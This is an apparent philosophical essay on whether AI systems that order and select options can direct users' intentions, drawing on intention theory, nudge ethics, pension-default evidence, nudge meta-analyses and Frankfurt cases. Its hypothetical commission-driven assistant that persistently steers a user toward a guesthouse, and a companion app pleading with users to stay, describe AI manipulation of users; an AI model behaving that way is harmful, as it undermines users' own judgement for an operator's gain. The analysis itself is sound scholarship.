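# Can an AI that only structures choices direct its user's intentions?

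## Intentions, choices and the kinds of influence

Choice architecture is how one party selects, orders, words and presets the options that another person chooses from. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008, mainly with governments, employers and shops in mind. AI systems now do much of the same work when they rank search results, complete sentences, propose itineraries and recommend products. Most of them don't command or forbid anything, and the user decides. Whether such a system can still direct what its user intends depends partly on how the system works and partly on what "intend" and "direct" mean.

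Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan a quiet weekend away, within three hours by train and for less than 300 euros. The assistant lists a cabin by a lake, a guesthouse in a fishing town and a small hotel in a cathedral city. She picks the guesthouse and tells the assistant to book it. The booking seems to carry out her intention, since she asked for the plan, made the choice and could have closed the window at any point, although she had no intention concerning that guesthouse or town before she saw the list, and with a different list she would probably have booked something else.

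### What an intention is

An intention is a commitment to do something, which settles the matter for the person who has it and gives her later planning a starting point. A desire can be very strong without involving this commitment. The user may have wanted for years to see the sea in winter, more than anything else for her free weekends, without ever deciding to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's terms to explain that even a predominant desire falls short of an intention, because an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and feeds into reasoning about means.

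Bratman (1987) built his theory on the idea that intentions are elements of partial plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention leaves nearly everything open, including how he will get from the hotel to the airport, and so it poses a problem for him to solve. Intentions also rule out options, as his plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Bratman argues that people plan in this piecemeal way because they often lack the time to deliberate at the moment of action, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

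The user's request on Thursday is a partial plan of this kind. She has committed to going away on Saturday but has left open where. Her commitment acts as a filter that rules out a trip for 500 euros or a town with a music festival, and the assistant works with the options that remain.

Bratman's other main point concerns stability. People do not normally reopen a settled question, and he thinks this is often reasonable even when reopening it would change the answer. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and learns on the way there of a string quartet, has some reason to reconsider, but doing so takes effort, and other plans already depend on the first decision. If the quartet is only slightly better, it can be reasonable to go to the theatre anyway. This has a consequence for the weekend trip that Bratman does not discuss. Once the user has settled on the guesthouse and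 told a friend, a nicer cabin that turns up on Friday must be better by enough to justify the effort of reconsidering. The options on Thursday's list did not have to meet that condition. Influence while a person is filling in a plan should therefore have more effect than the same influence a day later.

Philosophers dispute parts of this picture. Donald Davidson identified an intention with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people can choose between options while knowing that neither is best. The lake, the sea and the cathedral may well be too different to rank, yet she can still choose one. When her reasons don't decide between them, a photograph or a position in a list can determine her choice without her having made any mistake. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu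 2013) defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. If that view is right, an assistant could direct an intention only by influencing what the user wants or what she believes will get it for her, and the puzzle about the guesthouse would remain.

### Three levels, and which of them the assistant touched

A more fine-grained description comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, distinguishes three levels of intention by the job each one does:

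- A distal intention fixes an end and often a rough plan, in terms general enough to hold before the person knows the situation she will act in. "Visit Rome in May" is an example.
- A proximal intention anchors that plan in the situation at hand and starts the action: "book this flight".
- A motor intention sets the details of the bodily movement, mostly outside awareness.

Each level passes a specification to the level below, which fills in more of it. The lowest level has some independence. In an experiment that Pacherie describes, participants pointed at a target and were told to follow it if it jumped and stop if it changed colour. When the target jumped and changed colour at the same time, participants moving at certain speeds quickly corrected towards the new position instead of stopping. Chiara Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of what Pacherie places at this level does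 not meet the conditions for being an intention, but little in this report depends on that dispute. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, revisited the three-level model ten years later.

In the weekend example, the distal intention is to have a quiet weekend away, the proximal intention is to book this guesthouse now, and the motor intention guides the finger to the button. The assistant didn't change the distal intention, but it supplied the content of the proximal one. A system can thus accept a user's goal, serve it faithfully, and still have a large part in determining what she does about it. Anyone who checks only whether the user's goals changed will miss this influence.

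The first qualification is that, in Pacherie's account, the distal intention stays active after the proximal one forms. Through it, the person keeps what Pacherie calls rational control, which includes watching for side effects and dropping a course of action that defeats the reasons behind it. If the user reads that the guesthouse stands above a nightclub, her intention to have a quiet weekend should keep her from booking a room there. The second qualification is that people make some decisions on the fly, without an earlier plan. A person who opens an app with nothing in mind has no distal intention that the system could respect or that they could check the next step against.

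How much the assistant contributed also depends on how the plan was open. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, uses Bratman's and Pacherie's ideas to sort the details that a request leaves unsettled. Some details don't matter to the user, so any reasonable choice will do (which train carriage, for example). Others she has already decided but not mentioned, such as that she wants to go to the sea. On the rest she is undecided but not indifferent: she would accept some proposals and reject others, and she works out what she wants as she sees them. In this last case a list of options helps to form her answer, whereas if she had already decided on the sea, the list can only include or miss what she had in mind. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment.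 Their own scheme records who determined the system's reading of a request, but deliberately leaves aside the harder question of how the user's attitudes arose.

### Nudge, persuasion, manipulation, coercion

The list is choice architecture because it shows three trips instead of thirty, in a particular order, each with one photograph. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing their costs much. The assistant's designers are nudging users if they put rail trips above car trips because people tend to choose options near the top. The best-known nudges are defaults, which take effect unless the person acts.

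Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. An example is "The forecast is rain at the lake until Monday," provided the forecast is real.

Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make the alternatives unacceptable. An employer coerces the user if he tells her to spend the weekend at the company retreat or lose her job.

Manipulation is influence through trickery, pressure or interference with a person's response to reasons, as distinct from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the running example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya to do X instead of Y and so makes her feel guilty for preferring Y.

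Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves them alone and, in his words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The employer changed the consequences of staying at home, whereas Irving left Tonya's alternatives as they were and influenced how she decided. Raz's contrast explains why a system that only structures choices will seldom coerce anyone. Omission is harder to classify. If the assistant leaves out a fourth trip that the user would have preferred, she could still book it, so her options in Raz's sense are intact, but she knows about fewer of them. Such an omission therefore counts as manipulation, if it is objectionable at all. Pressure is hard to classify for a different reason, since a sulking friend does make saying no more unpleasant. A companion app that pleads with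 its user to stay is the natural case for examining it.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some theories define it as bypassing or undermining reason, others as trickery and others as pressure, while hybrid theories combine these and a minority of philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. This disagreement makes it hard to say which nudges are manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the ordering of a list well but misses nagging and guilt trips, since their targets can hardly fail to notice them. Defining it as any non-rational influence would include wearing a good shirt to a job interview. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. One act can be both a nudge and manipulation, because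 a nudge is a kind of change to the setting and manipulation is a way of treating someone's judgement.

Anne Barnhill, whom the encyclopedia discusses, argues that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying and examining the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint. This is good advice for assessing AI systems, because their influence may have one such feature and lack the rest.

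### Three readings of "direct"

The weakest reading of "direct" is too weak to separate steering from merely having effects. On this reading, anything that makes a difference to an intention directs it, so a list of options directs the user if another list would have led to another booking. The answer to the title question is then yes, because nearly any system that orders options will sometimes make such a difference, but so will the weather or a friend's holiday photographs.

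The cases that follow use a stronger reading as their working definition. To direct an intention is to select what another person comes to intend, and to adjust one's influence if the person does not come to intend it. Suppose the assistant's operator earns a commission on the guesthouse. One version of the assistant lists the guesthouse, then books whatever the user chooses. When she picks the cabin, another version brings up the cabin's worst review, then finds a discount on the guesthouse, then raises the subject again on Friday. Only the second version directs her intention under this definition.

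Whether the assistant directed the user in the example depends on what it would have done if she had chosen differently, and one successful exchange cannot show this. She accepted the guesthouse at once, so the persistent version would have had no occasion to adjust and could have produced an identical transcript. An investigator would have to look at how the system picks its next message, or compare many users who gave different answers.

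The strongest reading equates directing with control. For Daniel Dennett, to control something is to be able to drive it into whichever of its normal states one wants. This depends on feedback. A drone pilot, for example, needs current information about what each push of the joystick has done (Dennett, 2019). The persistent assistant also uses feedback when it reacts to a refusal, so Dennett's definition differs from the working one in the range of outcomes it requires. A pilot who could correct for wind but could only turn the drone left would not control it. A persistent salesman with one product similarly directs his customers, sometimes successfully, but controls very few of them. To control the user's intentions for the weekend, the assistant would have to be able to get her to book the cabin, book the hotel or stay at home, whichever its operator wanted. Nothing in the exchange suggests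 that it could.

For the opening example, the answer is yes if directing means making a difference, and almost certainly no if it means control. Under the working definition, the answer depends on facts about the assistant that we can't learn from the conversation.

### Five questions for the cases

The working definition leaves out much of what people object to in manipulation, so it needs to be supplemented. Five questions together cover the subject, and each has its own history in philosophy.

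| | Question |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Would another arrangement have produced another intention? |
| Aim | Was the arrangement selected because it produces this one? |
| Route | Does it work through the person's reasons? |
| Resistibility | Could the person notice and refuse at little cost? |
| Endorsement | Would the person stand by the intention on learning how it arose? |

The idea of dependence comes from counterfactual theories of causation, on which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Her choice of the guesthouse probably depended on the assistant in this sense. Her decision to go away for the weekend did not, since she had made it before the assistant responded. A claim about dependence therefore needs to specify which level of intention it concerns.

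For people, the question of aim belongs to the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and one could ask a travel agent why she put the guesthouse on the list. But there may be no one to ask about a ranking rule that a computer has learned from past bookings. The philosophy of biology offers a better model for such a rule. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and pumping is their function because it explains why hearts exist. Likewise, if training kept a style of list because such lists led to bookings, bookings are the list's aim even though nobody thought about this user. The user's intention to book the guesthouse was a by-product if the assistant simply matched trips to her request, but it was the aim if the guesthouse was listed because of the commission.

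Some defenders of nudges reply that the designer's aim cannot matter much, since every list must have some order and every order will favour something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example set in a packed subway car. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The defenders' reply has some force against blaming a designer for every effect of an order she had to choose somehow, but none if she picked the order for its effect.

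Raz and the theorists of manipulation ask whether an influence works through a person's reasons or by some other route. The list in the example does both. The prices, travel times and descriptions give the user reasons if they are accurate, but a trip's position on the list does not. On Massimo Renzo's account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons. If the three trips really are on a par, the user loses nothing she had reason to care about when list position breaks the tie. It would matter if the order led her to overlook a trip that suited her better, and it would be worse if someone had arranged the list to do that. Michael Klenk's theory requires less for manipulation, only that the influencer disregard whether the method reveals reasons to the person. A designer who tests lists only for bookings might well meet that condition.

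The idea of resistibility draws on the study of coercion and informed consent. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that he will be upset if the patient doesn't. The patient could refuse, though not comfortably, and they count the case as manipulation, somewhere between persuasion and force. Refusing the assistant is far easier, since the user can type "something else, please" and see new trips. But its influence can still be hard to resist because it is harder to notice. The user can see the order of the list, but not the trips the assistant left out or the rule it used to choose among them, and people seldom refuse an influence they don't know is there.

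The idea of endorsement goes back to Harry Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave acting on a desire with which the agent identifies a central place in free action. Suppose the user learns on Sunday that the guesthouse was on her list because of a commission. She may not mind, because the place was quiet and cheap and she liked the sea, or she may feel used. If she doesn't mind, that matters, but it does not show that nobody directed her. In another version of Tonya's story, she has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She might well thank him afterwards, but he would still have manipulated her, and most people would think it better if he had found another way to help.

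## Defaults and framing: the cafeteria and the pension plan

Thaler and Sunstein's example of a choice architect in *Nudge* (2008) is Carolyn, who runs the school cafeterias of a large city. She can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25% by rearranging the dishes, without changing the menu. She could arrange the food to make the pupils best off, at random, for profit, or to please the suppliers who pay the largest bribes. She could also try to give the pupils what they would have chosen on their own, but this makes little sense if their choices depend on where the food is placed. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement that makes the pupils best off. Carolyn is an illustration, so the 25% figure is not evidence of how strong such effects are.

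*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) provides good evidence from a large American company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a retirement account that takes contributions out of a worker's pay. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new employees unless they declined, and put 3% of their salary into a low-risk money market fund. They could leave the plan or change the contribution rate or the fund.

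Wording can also influence choices. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure.

These arrangements affect intentions differently. A pupil who takes an apple because it stood at eye level has a proximal intention to take it, while her distal intention was only to have lunch. The patient forms a distal intention about something that matters greatly to her, and probably thinks hard about it. The worker who throws away the letter about the pension plan may form no intention about her pension. Money leaves her pay because she did nothing, and she has not settled the question in Bratman's sense. She may form an intention later, such as when she counts on the account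 in deciding when to retire. Until then, the default has directed her savings without directing her intentions. Counting enrolments can't show whether a default has directed intentions as well as savings.

### Why people keep a default

Effort is the most obvious reason workers keep the default. To leave the plan or change the contribution, a worker has to find the form and decide what she wants instead. This is little trouble compared with the money at stake, but she won't see that money for thirty years, so she can always put the task off until next month. Madrian and Shea attribute part of the default's effect to this inertia.

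They attribute another part to implied endorsement, because employees seemed to take the default as investment advice. A substantial fraction of those hired under automatic enrolment kept both the 3% contribution rate and the money market fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. A new employee who knows nothing about pensions could reasonably think the company chose 3% because it is a sensible rate.

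Defaults also set a reference point, and people usually give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A worker in the plan who considers leaving sees a smaller pension, while one outside it who considers joining sees a smaller pay cheque, so each has some tendency to stay where she is. The surgeon's wording probably works similarly, since "10% die" presents the operation as a threat to a life the patient still has.

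These mechanisms influence the worker by different routes. Implied endorsement gives her a reason to accept the default, and a good one if the company knows about pensions and wants her to do well. The nuisance of filling in a form is a reason to put it off, but has no bearing on how much she should save. A reference point changes only how heavily she weighs what she already knows. They can all affect the same worker, and the enrolment figures show only their combined effect.

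### Counting the people a default moves

Employees who must sign up do so gradually, so measuring the effect requires comparing employees who have been at the company equally long. Among those with between three and fifteen months of service, Madrian and Shea found that about 37% had joined under the old rule and about 86% under automatic enrolment. Suppose that the two groups were alike apart from the rule, and that nobody would both join if left out and leave if enrolled. Then of 100 workers, the 37 who joined under the old rule would be in the plan under either rule, the 14 who stayed out despite automatic enrolment would be out under either rule, and the remaining 49 would follow the default.

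| Workers | Must sign up | Automatic enrolment | Of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol under either rule | in | in | 37 |
| Follow the default | out | in | 49 |
| Enrol under neither rule | out | out | 14 |

The assumption about contrary workers affects the estimate of how many workers follow the default. If there were five contrary workers, they would be among both the 37 who joined under the old rule and the 14 who stayed out under the new one. Then 32 workers would enrol under either rule, nine would enrol under neither, and 54 would follow the default. There can't be more than 14 contrary workers, so between 49 and 63 workers follow the default. The number is probably close to 49, because few people are likely to refuse a pension just because it is the default.

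The company can therefore know how many people its default will move without knowing which ones. Under automatic enrolment, it can identify the 14 who declined, whom the default did not move. But it can't tell which of the 86 in the plan would have signed up anyway and which are there because of the default. A randomly chosen member of the plan has a 49 in 86 chance, or 57%, of being there because of the default. Interviews might help a little, but a worker may not know whether she would have signed up on her own.

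A year later, about 49% of the employees hired under the old rule were in the plan, 12 points more than before. So perhaps a dozen of the 49 extra workers per hundred who joined under automatic enrolment would have joined within another year anyway.

The default also affects the 37 who enrol under either rule, because it influences how much they save. A worker who would have signed up and chosen 6% may leave the setting at 3%. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that higher participation and the low default savings rate roughly offset each other in the sample studied, so employees on average accumulated about as much as before, although automatic enrolment did increase saving among those who saved least. The company presumably aimed to get more people into the plan and probably didn't want its keenest savers to save less, so their reduced contributions were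 a by-product.

Automatic enrolment thus scores high on dependence and aim, but it does not meet the working definition of directing an intention, even for workers who do form one. If a worker opts out, the company processes the form and does nothing further. Britain's pension rules come closer to meeting the definition, since about every three years employers must re-enrol eligible workers who have opted out. But they treat every such worker the same way, whatever her reasons for leaving. Tailoring influence to each person requires information about that person. The 1998 company did not use such information, while a continually updated feed collects it all day. Sunstein's later case for AI advisers also relies on tailoring the help to the individual.

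### How strong nudges are

Most nudges do much less than automatic enrolment. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. An effect of that size on intelligence would be about six and a half IQ points. An earlier review, *The efficacy of nudge theory strategies in influencing adult dietary behaviour* (Arno and Thomas, 2016), reported that nudges increased healthy food choices by 15.3% on average.

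Such averages are too high if journals prefer studies that find an effect, because studies that find none then go unpublished. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. Their average fell to 0.31 when they corrected for moderate bias, and to 0.08 when they assumed severe bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, avoided choosing between the two by combining many statistical models of the bias, giving more weight to those that better predicted the observed data. The average dropped to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14.

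The title of that paper is easy to misread, because the data barely favoured either a zero or a nonzero average effect overall. They did count against an average effect for nudges that supply information and for those that offer assistance, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, such as defaults, the corrected average was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, read the same data much as their title suggests, but named defaults as an exception.

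Maier and colleagues also found evidence that effects varied between studies in every domain except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average is zero. In finance, the corrected average was 0.00. Automatic enrolment is a financial nudge with a very large effect, so either the analysis included few nudges like it or the correction lowered the average too much.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the correction removed too much. The models behind the low averages assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the observed effects are positive, which fits the models only if researchers left negative results unpublished. The same data would arise if nudges seldom backfire, most do very little and a few do a lot. In Szaszi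 and colleagues' model, the average nudge has an effect of −0.01, but the nudges that work in the intended direction average 0.44. Replication Index's own method, applied to positive results alone, gives 0.37, with a wide interval (0.14 to 0.60). These higher averages cover only nudges that work, and someone about to try a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will be one of them.

One cafeteria study in the pool has a misleadingly large effect size. On some days the cafeteria served larger portions, and customers ate more. The recorded effect was 3.08, which is enormous for psychology. According to Replication Index, many customers finished the dish and so had identical scores, which made the standard deviation, by which the effect is divided, very small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Serving more food also may not be a nudge at all.

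Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the guesswork about missing studies by comparing published experiments with every trial run by two large "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The units ran 126 trials with 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in academic journals raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those of the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication and to the small samples in academic studies, in which an effect is statistically significant only if it happens to look large. The academic studies had 484 participants on average, against about 10,000 in the government trials.

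The blog Data Colada objects that both figures are averages of dissimilar interventions. A letter about an unpaid fine and a change to the canteen counter have no common effect to estimate, and the journal studies and nudge units tested different mixes of interventions. This is a fair objection to calling 1.4 points "the effect of nudging", but the figures still give reason to doubt that a government letter will do as well as a published experiment.

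Newer syntheses have pooled meta-analyses. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that covers 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,327 randomised trials but mixes nudges with financial incentives and "boosts", which teach people skills.

| Synthesis | What it pooled | Average before correction | Average after correction |
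|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 447 effects of nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Hu and colleagues, as reported in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and boosts | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The two corrected values for Hu and colleagues differ by a factor of about seventy, which shows how unsettled the statistics are. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) complicates them further by finding that p-hacking (reworking an analysis until the result is significant) may have offset some of the publication bias in the nudge literature. In Hu and colleagues' data, structural nudges had a larger average effect than informational ones (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

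It seems safe to conclude that a typical nudge moves few people and that some defaults move many. An average effect of 1.4 percentage points still means about 14,000 more people in every million. An effect that small can matter a great deal to a government or a company, but it barely helps predict what any one person will do.

### Defaults that people know about

Default effects don't seem to require secrecy. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the form had a default option. They told the others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also concludes, from research on nudges more widely,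 that disclosure makes no difference and that whether people respond depends on whether they already wanted the option.

How defaults work makes this less surprising. A worker who learns that the company preset her contribution still has to fill in a form to change it. If she took the setting as advice, disclosure may even confirm that it was.

The finding matters for theories that define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler's description of manipulation as succeeding "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. A default that works equally well after disclosure does not fit that description. But people can be told that a default exists without being told who chose it and why. If the company had picked the money market fund because the fund's manager paid it a commission, employees who learned this might react quite differently. Most of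 them might also still do nothing, which would be weak evidence that they approve.

### Whose judgement decides

Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges respect freedom because people can easily avoid them. In *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge*, Yashar Saghai (2013) makes this condition more precise by requiring that the options remain available and that the influence be easy to resist. A person can easily resist it if she can notice that something is pushing her towards an option and can hold back the inclination it produces, and if nothing in the situation makes either hard to do. She doesn't have to actually notice the influence, as long as she could do so without much effort.

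The pension default meets Saghai's condition fairly well, since the company announced it and employees had time to decline. The surgeon's wording is more doubtful. The patient could work out that 90% survival means 10% mortality, but she is frightened and may have no reason to suspect that the wording matters. The wording can therefore fail the condition even though it leaves all her options open.

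The number of people who resist a default is a poor measure of how easy it is to resist. Only 14 of 100 declined the pension, but this doesn't show that the others found declining hard, because most people may be content to have a pension. If susceptibility depends on what people already want, as the review suggests, those who firmly want something else tend to get it. The harder case is someone with no firm view, who has no competing preference that would lead them to resist.

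Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, think that keeping options open is not enough to protect a person's autonomy, which also includes control over her own evaluation of the alternatives. When a choice architect uses a flaw in her decision-making to steer her, her action partly reflects the architect's tactics instead of her own judgement. This can be true even if the choice is good for her and she could have chosen otherwise. The objection applies most clearly when the architect relies on people being too lazy or too easily swayed by wording to decide for themselves. It does not apply to nudges that inform or persuade.

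Hausman and Welch's objection doesn't apply to the 14 who declined the pension plan, and it barely applies to those who would have joined anyway. The 49 would have stayed out under the old rule through the same inertia that keeps them in under the new one, so neither result reflects their judgement very well. For most of them, the company replaced an outcome nobody had chosen, not a view they had reached by evaluating pensions. The objection is much stronger in the surgeon's case, because the patient is actively making up her mind and the wording affects how she does it.

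In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, Neil Levy (2019) replies that many nudges do give people reasons. A default, or a dish in a prominent place, is an implicit recommendation, and it is often rational to follow the recommendation of someone who knows more. A surgeon who mentions survival suggests that she thinks well of the operation, and on Levy's account a patient who responds to this is treating her wording as evidence of her opinion. If he is right, an influence doesn't bypass people's reason just because they respond quickly and without much thought.

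Levy's reply is a better explanation of why people keep defaults than laziness alone. It doesn't explain the whole effect, because the bother of filling in a form also keeps people in a default, and that bother isn't a recommendation. On Levy's account, how good a reason the patient or employee gets also depends on the architect's aim. Suppose a surgeon says "90% survive" to every patient because the hospital needs the income. The patient can't tell this from an honest hint and responds in the same way, but the recommendation she takes from it is worthless. Even an honest hint is harder to question than an open recommendation. If the surgeon says "I would have the operation", the patient can ask why, but she is unlikely to question a recommendation she doesn't know she has received.

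Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reports a related objection from medical ethics, that informed consent requires a doctor to tell the whole truth and that nudging falls short of this even when every statement is accurate. Giving both figures would answer much of the objection.

Dung also considers whether the small effects of nudges should reassure their critics. Defenders need nudges to work, but the better they work, the more one may worry about whether people can resist them. Dung does not think weak nudges solve this problem, because as a nudge becomes less effective, its benefits shrink faster than its faults. His clearest example is secrecy. A government that conceals how it is trying to influence people escapes their scrutiny whether it moves 1% of them or 50%. His argument is less clear for objections like Hausman and Welch's. Someone whom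 a nudge fails to move has presumably kept her own judgement, so the harm they describe should shrink along with the effect.

### Whether some arrangement is inevitable

The defenders' reply that every list must have some order applies to these cases too. Some food must be at eye level in Carolyn's cafeteria. A worker who does nothing must be either enrolled in the pension plan or not. A surgeon who gives both figures still has to say one first.

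The facts behind this argument are mostly right, but they leave designers more freedom than it implies. The company could require everyone to tick "yes" or "no" to the pension before starting work, so that nobody ends up in or out by doing nothing. The form would still have an order and a wording. Carolyn could arrange the dishes at random each morning. Her pupils would still take what was at eye level, but nobody would have put it there for that reason. Designers therefore can't avoid affecting what people choose, but they don't have to select an arrangement for its effects.

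The subway example, in which Jones bumps his rival out of the door, tests the step from "some influence is inevitable" to "this influence is acceptable". A defender of nudges can fairly answer that Jones meant to do harm, while Carolyn means to do good. Suppose instead that Jones sees the door closing on a stranger's arm and uses the crush to push the stranger clear. Few people would object. But the push is justified because the stranger's arm is in the door, and it would be just as justified in an otherwise empty car, where no bumping was inevitable.

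The counterexample thus defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that deliberate nudges are wrong. Someone who chooses an arrangement for its effect needs a justification that refers to the effect and to how the arrangement produces it. Carolyn has one if she puts the fruit at eye level for the pupils' health. If inevitability alone were enough, it would equally justify giving the space to the supplier who paid the largest bribe, since something had to go there.

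## Thought experiments on control without interference

The pension company could not tell which of its members the default had influenced, and in real life people can seldom be certain what caused a decision. Philosophers avoid this problem by inventing cases in which they stipulate the cause. Many of these cases come from the debate about free will, where philosophers dispute whether a person deserves blame for what he did. Whether somebody else directed him is a separate question, and the cases are useful partly because the two questions can have different answers.

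### The man who never has to step in

In 1969 nearly all philosophers accepted that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he had some alternative to it. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that this principle is false, beginning with cases of threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He does it. Frankfurt thinks that whether the threat excuses Jones depends on what moved him to act. A stubborn Jones, who sticks to his decisions at any cost, would have done the same thing regardless of the threat. A terrified Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, so he isn't responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for his earlier decision. A more ordinary Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts only on the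 reasons he already had. Frankfurt holds this Jones fully responsible.

A critic can reply that the ordinary Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, which in later retellings is to shoot Smith, but would prefer not to intervene. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and acts only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would really leave Jones no alternative. To explain how Black could know in time, Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Jones decides to shoot Smith for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene.

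Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as guilty as if Black had been absent. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black's readiness to intervene did not help cause the act. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt instead proposes the narrower principle that a person isn't responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

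*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common objection, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so Jones still had a slight alternative. That is true of the story as Frankfurt tells it, but a sign such as a twitch is a poor basis for moral responsibility, because Jones doesn't choose it or know that anything depends on it. Some philosophers who share Frankfurt's wider outlook also reject his argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything, but holds that stories like this one should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense principle to give it up.

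These objections concern blame. Even if Jones kept some alternative, Black did not direct him, because Black did nothing to him. Black comes close to the working definition of directing an intention, since he had selected what Jones was to intend and would have taken steps if Jones had not intended it. He falls short because he exerted no influence. If Black could have driven Jones to either decision, he had control over Jones in Dennett's sense but did not use it.

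This depends on Black staying hidden. If Jones knew about him, he might shoot Smith because resisting seemed pointless, and then Black's readiness alone would have influenced Jones. Frankfurt also notes that a machine, or natural forces with no purpose, could take Black's place. With natural forces, Jones would have just as little choice, but nobody would be directing him even if the forces did intervene.

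The case also exposes a weakness in the question of dependence. Jones would have formed the same intention without Black, which correctly implies that Black did not direct him. But Jones would also have formed it without his grudge against Smith, because Black would have intervened. By this test the grudge made no difference, although it was what moved him. The test is misleading whenever a backup is ready to step in, so one has to find out what actually produced the intention. Suppose Black watches a hundred men, and seventy decide to shoot without his intervention. He makes the other thirty decide to shoot, and those thirty are the only ones he has directed, though all hundred shoot.

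### The designed murderer

Other invented cases put the interference inside the person's mind or history and leave him to reason his way to the act. They are meant to challenge compatibilism, the view that people could act freely and deserve blame even if determinism were true. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at some past time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists have proposed several accounts of how an act must come from the agent to be free. Their opponents ask what would follow if somebody had deliberately installed the mental structure that such an account requires.

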